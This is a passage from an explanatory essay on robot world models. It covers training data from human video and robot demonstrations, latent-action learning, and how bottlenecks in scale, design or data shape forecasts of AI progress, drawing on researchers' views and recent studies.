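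Ma and colleagues attribute the result to variety, because the robots mostly worked in a few laboratories while the people moved through homes, workshops and kitchens. An hour of human video also contains more activity. Their 100-hour samples held about 45,000 human movements and about 8,000 robot ones, so matching the two by hours favoured the human video. The study's success rates of 90% or more on a real robot come from a comparison with a model that had neither kind of pretraining, so they don't show that human video beats robot data on a real robot.

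Both copies still needed the demonstrations, so human video did not replace robot data. *Entangle* (2026) varied the amount of data that matches human movements with robot ones. Without any, a pretrained model scored zero on all six real-robot tasks. With 10% of the matched data it averaged 40.8, and with all of it 83.5. A small share was enough to teach the robot which object to move and where, but folding a towel with two arms took at least half. The zero may exaggerate the need for matched data, because that version of the model also skipped the final stage of training.

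### Inferring actions from ordinary video

Most video has no record of actions, and estimating them from hand positions works only when the hands are visible. *Ego4WAM* (2026) reports that reliable action labels become harder to obtain as collections grow, because software loses track of hands and cameras. Latent-action learning avoids labels by training a network to learn its own representation of each change in the video.

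*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model on a large collection of YouTube videos. The model's states are features from V-JEPA 2. One network compares the current state s[t] with the next state s[t+1] and produces a list of 128 numbers, z[t], called a latent action. The world model then predicts s[t+1] from the earlier states and z[t]. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error.

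The model could copy the whole next state into z[t], which would make prediction trivial and the latent action useless, so the team limited how much information z[t] could carry. Adding noise to z[t] worked, as did pushing most of its numbers towards zero. Restricting z[t] to a fixed set of codes, a common choice in earlier work, gave predictions only slightly better than those of a model with no latent actions, and the codes couldn't properly represent a person walking into a room.

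A latent action has no connection to a robot's motors, so the team trained a small additional network to translate known commands into latent actions. With this translator, the world model planned simple navigation and robot-arm tasks about as well as models trained on labelled actions. Training the translator still requires some labelled data, but much less than training a whole world model would.

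Other groups have used inferred actions to train robots directly. In *LAPT-Scale* (2026), a real robot's success rate rose from 63.3% to 85.0% as the amount of human video with inferred actions grew from 1,000 to 5,000 hours. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) extracts latent actions from an existing video generator and reports better results than π0.5, a well-known robot model, on two real-robot tasks.

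These methods recover information already in the footage, but they don't perform new experiments. A latent action describes what changed between two frames, which could be caused by a hand, the wind or a moving camera. If everyone in the videos pushes the block towards its target, the latent actions will describe only pushes towards the target.

### Fifty hours of video for every hour of robot data

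Ma and colleagues also compared the supply of each kind of data:

| Collection | Hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| HumanNet | 1,000,000 | Web videos of human activity |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Factory workers wearing cameras |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | A fleet of 100 robots |
| Open X-Embodiment | about 2,000–3,000 | 60 robot datasets combined |
| DROID | 350 | 50 people operating robots over 12 months |

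They estimate that all public robot data comes to about 20,000 hours, so HumanNet alone is 50 times larger. Some companies hold over 10,000 hours privately. Larger totals usually include simulation or recordings from several existing collections, as with the data used for *RoboJEPA*.

Much of the robot data is also repetitive. *OSCAR* (2026), which trains a world model for many kinds of robot, notes that most of AgiBot World's million clips show almost the same environments or tasks. It filtered several public datasets and kept only about 5% of their 1.7 million robot episodes.

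No reliable figure exists for how fast the supply is growing. AgiBot World appeared about a year after DROID and is more than eight times larger, but two datasets don't establish a trend. Ma and colleagues expect the volume to grow only in proportion to the number of robots and the budget, because each hour of data takes an operator an hour to record. Even so, matching HumanNet's million hours is feasible. Ma and colleagues estimate that a low-cost station costs about $20,000, so a thousand would cost about $20 million. If each recorded 1,000 hours a year, they would produce a million hours in one year, although the operators' wages would probably cost more than the robots.

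### A scaling problem or a separate bottleneck

The experiments suggest that world models mostly need a different kind of data. If they only needed more robot hours, that would be a scaling problem. In the block-pushing task, Bateman and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of data levelled off at different degrees of control as the datasets grew, so each kind of data had its own floor in scaling-law terms. Likewise, Ma and colleagues found that 50 times more robot data gave almost no benefit on unfamiliar tasks.

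Once the data are varied enough, scale matters again. The error on unfamiliar tasks was still falling at 5,000 hours of human video, and the success rate in *LAPT-Scale* rose with the number of hours. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) calls the scarcity of data with actions a primary bottleneck, but also reports that the training loss of video world models kept falling as they grew from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. Both can be true, because a larger model can keep getting better at predicting typical footage without learning what would happen if someone acted differently.

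A shortage of informative interaction is therefore best treated as a separate bottleneck. A company can shorten a training run by buying more computer chips, but a robot pushing a block has to wait for it to stop sliding before trying another push.

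## What each answer implies for forecasts of AI progress

If scale is the only obstacle, a forecaster can estimate a date from how much more compute and data a model needs and how fast companies are adding them. If the obstacle is design, the date depends on when somebody has the right idea, and past growth in computing power is a poor guide to that. If the obstacle is a shortage of robot data, the date is harder to predict than in the first case but easier than in the second. It depends on how many robots companies build and how many people they pay to operate them, and companies can budget for both.

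### Two forecasts for the same ability

Suppose a robot's world model would become good enough for ordinary housework if it were trained with 1,000 times today's compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has been growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes ln 1000 / ln 4.1, or about 4.9 years. If the forecaster is unsure of the multiple and gives a 50% chance that it lies between 100 and 10,000, the corresponding range is 3.3 to 6.5 years.

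Now suppose instead that the ability needs a new design as important as the transformer. Scott Alexander estimates the wait for one in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The transformer is nine years old, so Alexander gives even odds of a comparable advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. A formula that fits both numbers is

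P(t) = t/(t + 9)

where P(t) is the probability that the discovery comes within t years.

| Probability that the ability has arrived | If scale is the bottleneck | If design is the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3 years | 3 years |
| 50% | 4.9 years | 9 years |
| 75% | 6.5 years | 27 years |
| 90% | 8.0 years | 81 years |

(The scale column assumes a bell curve over powers of ten of compute.)

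The first row is almost the same in both columns, so believing that AI needs a new design is no reason to rule out the next few years. This is Alexander's main point. The columns differ in how long a slow outcome could take. A forecaster who thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely gets a median of 5.6 years, not much later than under scale alone, but also a 10% chance of waiting more than 36 years.

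Both columns are oversimplified. Alexander thinks Lindy's law overstates the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. But a new design might need years of development. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, though Alexander says companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they wouldn't have to repeat.

The scale column assumes that budgets keep growing at the same rate and that researchers can estimate the compute needed to within a factor of about ten. The two estimates for the Rubik's Cube videos, 24 and 420,000 PF-days, are almost seven years apart at 4.1-fold growth a year. The scale hypothesis gives a narrow forecast only where researchers have measured the scaling law well, which they haven't done for most physical abilities.

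### What leading researchers think is missing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, extrapolates most openly. Fortune (2025) quoted his view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across almost all kinds of thinking, "could come as early as 2026". *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, quotes his explanation that if you "eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", they seem likely to reach that level by 2026 or 2027. The same post quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying that about half of the company's effort goes into scaling. Much of the rest presumably goes into new ideas, which is a sensible hedge if either scale or architecture could be the bottleneck.

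Ilya Sutskever, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun all think a method is missing but disagree about which one. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practises for 100. Sutskever expects current methods to keep improving and then "peter out". He said companies prefer scaling anyway because they know roughly what they will get for their money, whereas research may produce nothing.

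Sutton objects that language models learn from what people wrote instead of from the consequences of their own actions. In September 2025, Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. They also stop learning once they are in use. In 2026 Sutton and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that no system in the field had learned a model and then planned with it. That goes too far, since MuZero learned a model and planned with it years ago, and *RoboJEPA* does the same with robot arms. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models whose abstractions the system discovered for itself, which is easier to defend.

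LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Smith (2025) reported that it aims to build systems that understand physics and have persistent memory. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) put its first funding round at a reported $1 billion. AMI Labs' statement of purpose, *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), repeats LeCun's argument that generative models handle unpredictable sensor data badly. In October 2026, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere (凤凰网, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

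Sutskever reasonably argues that a teenager learning to drive doesn't start from nothing, because evolution may have given people excellent vision and movement. He thinks the speed at which people learn mathematics and programming is better evidence, since evolution can't have prepared them for either. If he is right, AI lacks a general way of learning, and a better model of physics would not be enough to supply it.

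Fei-Fei Li, a computer-vision researcher who founded World Labs, has a view closer to LeCun's. NEXT Conference's *When AI learns to think in three dimensions* quotes Li calling language models "wordsmiths in the dark", because nothing connects their words to physical space. Li expects creative tools to come first and robots to follow in the medium term. According to Alexander, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

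People who doubt current methods don't always forecast distant dates. Sutskever predicted a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. Javed thinks that, with the right algorithms, a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts could be possible in 5 to 10 years. Nearly everyone quoted here runs or has founded a company whose funding depends on their being right, so their reasons deserve more weight than their dates.

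### A survey of researchers

In the best-known survey on the question, by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Over 60% thought, roughly as Marcus does, that a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning that it would work with explicit rules and concepts as well as learned numbers.

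The 475 participants came mainly from universities (67%) and North America (53%), so the survey underrepresents the companies that do most of the scaling. Participants could also choose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the section on AI with a physical body, and 75% of those agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). People who work on robots were presumably more likely to answer that section.

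The question about AGI covered all current approaches, so someone who doubts only language models and someone who doubts all neural networks would have given the same answer. The panel finished its work in spring 2025, before AI systems proved any famous conjectures, so the 76% is reasonable evidence of what academics believed then but weak evidence of what they believe now.

### How earlier predictions turned out

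In January 2022, LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, so even a vastly larger successor to GPT-3 would not know it.

This was wrong, because within about a year chatbots trained on text were answering the question correctly. LeCun may well have been right that hardly anybody had written the fact down, but a model can infer it from sentences about trays, trucks and tablecloths. The example soon became famous enough to appear in training data, but chatbots can also answer unpublished versions of it.

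The failed example is less damaging to LeCun's general position. "The object moves with the table" is a coarse prediction, but a robot needs to know whether a full glass will slide, tip or spill. Sutton would add that the chatbot has only predicted what a person would say about the table. Most vision-language models also did worse than guessing on the matched pairs of conservation videos. LeCun chose a bad example of a real weakness, but his mistake is still a reason to be wary of any claim that scaling can never teach a particular fact.

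In February 2024, OpenAI hoped that scaling would turn video generators into simulators of the physical world. That is still some way off. Nearly three years later, the best generator scores little more than half on the 40 physics experiments, and free fall still usually goes wrong. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can generate virtual worlds that people explore in real time, which is part of what OpenAI hoped for, but games can tolerate errors in physics that robots can't. OpenAI didn't set a date, so its expectation hasn't failed. So far, though, scaling has improved how generated worlds look much more than how accurately things move in them.

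The earliest date Amodei gave, 2026, has nearly passed. AI systems can now do some things that almost no person can, but they can't yet do everything an ordinary person can, so AGI has not arrived by the usual definition. His claim that it "could come as early as 2026" is not strictly false, because it described only a possibility.

### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

So far this section has treated scale and design as alternatives. The history of language models suggests that they are closely linked.

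Better algorithms let companies reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that these improvements reduced the compute required by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Many forecasts extend this trend as if it were a steady source of progress alongside growing budgets. The study also found that changes in scaling exponents contributed very little, which would mean that a better algorithm helps small and large models about equally.

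Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. The individual savings, including the one from switching from LSTMs to transformers, multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the measured saving from all of them combined was only a factor of 7.9. With estimates from the literature for changes they didn't test, the total was still less than 100, far below 22,000.

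Most of the difference seems to come from scale. When the team trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformers had a better scaling exponent, so their advantage grew with compute. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. The team then extrapolated to the budgets of 2023:

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 budgets | Does the saving grow with scale? |
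|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| All the other changes in the estimate | 2.6 times | No |
| Total | about 3,360 times | |

Savings multiply, so the team compared their logarithms. On that scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total (ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360)). Better data or many small improvements might explain the remaining factor of about 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000.

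The estimate of 352 is much less certain than the experiments behind it, because it extrapolates a very long way from transformers with at most 29 million parameters. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the estimate a lot, and few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well. The basic finding is more secure, because it agrees with earlier architecture comparisons by Tay's and Kaplan's teams.

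If the finding is right, extrapolating algorithmic progress from past years partly extrapolates compute, because the measured gain from an old idea rises as compute budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger models of the latest type would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. Algorithmic progress would also slow if budgets stopped growing. But a single change of architecture accounts for 72% of the total progress, which supports the view that design matters, and nobody could have predicted the date of that change from a trend.

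### Finding a design and recognising it

Sutskever argues that new ideas need surprisingly little compute. AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Confirming an idea may therefore take much more compute than developing it and first trying it out.

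Results from small models can fail to predict how large ones perform. The Evolved Transformer lost its early lead as it grew, and the robot models suddenly learned to push objects when trained with a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some designs make small models worse and large ones better. A laboratory with a small budget would reject such a design because it could test only small models.

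This complicates Alexander's second argument, that companies will hardly notice if language models stop improving. Alexander expects them to spend a few months trying proposals they already have, then keep scaling with whichever one works. That is plausible if one proposal is clearly better in a small test, but the search could take much longer if the right one looks ordinary until someone tests it at great expense.

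AI systems now write much of the code at the leading laboratories and do some of the research, including part of the search for new designs. If they made that search three times faster, the median wait in the Lindy estimate would drop from 9 years to 3, and the middle 50% range would shrink from 3–27 years to 1–9. The top of the range would still be nine times the bottom, because searching faster doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how much is left to search.

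Finding better algorithms faster also doesn't provide the compute needed to use them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. Suppose AI researchers improved the algorithms a hundredfold overnight, but existing compute could support only the first tenfold. The rest of the benefit would have to wait until training compute had grown tenfold, which takes about 20 months at 4.1-fold growth a year.

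*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that when progress depends on scale, the improvement available at a fixed budget may be much larger if that budget is large. A company with enormous data centres could then get a bigger jump from automated research than past experience with small models would suggest. So scale dependence could delay a burst of rapid progress or make it stronger, depending on how much compute is already available when new ideas are discovered.

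Data may limit progress on world models even if the ideas and the compute are ready. An AI system can test thousands of designs on simulated orbits or cubes, but Sutton argues that any simulation leaves out most of the world, such as the wear in a particular robot's motors. The interviewer replied that several driverless-car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that teams of engineers keep comparing those simulators with real roads and correcting them. That is a fair point, but AI systems might increasingly be able to do that work.

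### Proving theorems and predicting collisions

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That same year, Claude Opus 5.5 did little better than chance on shell games with 50 swaps. The video generators that get free fall wrong are separate systems from Claude.

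Sutton and LeCun each explain this contrast. Sutton says that the rules of mathematics are known. Lean determines exactly what follows from each step, so a system can search for a proof without first learning how its world works. LeCun says that language models do well at mathematics and programming because these involve predictable sequences, while most of the real world is much harder to predict. A proof checker also shows quickly and reliably whether each attempt is correct. A robot that pushes a block has to learn the rules from experience, and each attempt takes time and can break something.

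Forecasters should therefore make separate forecasts for different kinds of work. Programming, mathematics and much of AI research depend very little on predicting how objects collide, so failures on physics benchmarks are not a reason to expect slow progress in those fields. Housework, surgery and factory work do depend on predicting collisions. Likewise, success at mathematics doesn't show that more scale will correct a video model's errors about gravity.

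Learned models can also do well on physical problems. In weather forecasting, they now often beat simulators built on the equations of physics. They have decades of detailed records of the atmosphere's state to learn from, and each forecast can be checked against the real weather within days. Robots lack both advantages for now, which is a better reason to expect them to lag than any general claim that neural networks can't learn physics.

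Progress in language models may speed up progress in physical AI, because designing a better video model doesn't require an accurate sense of how a ball falls. A language model that loses track of a ball under a cup can still write the code for a new kind of memory, train a model that uses it on a thousand shell games and read the results. If language models become very good at this kind of research, a shortage of ideas might not delay physical AI for long, even if language models never learn much physics. Robots would still have to collect their data in real time.
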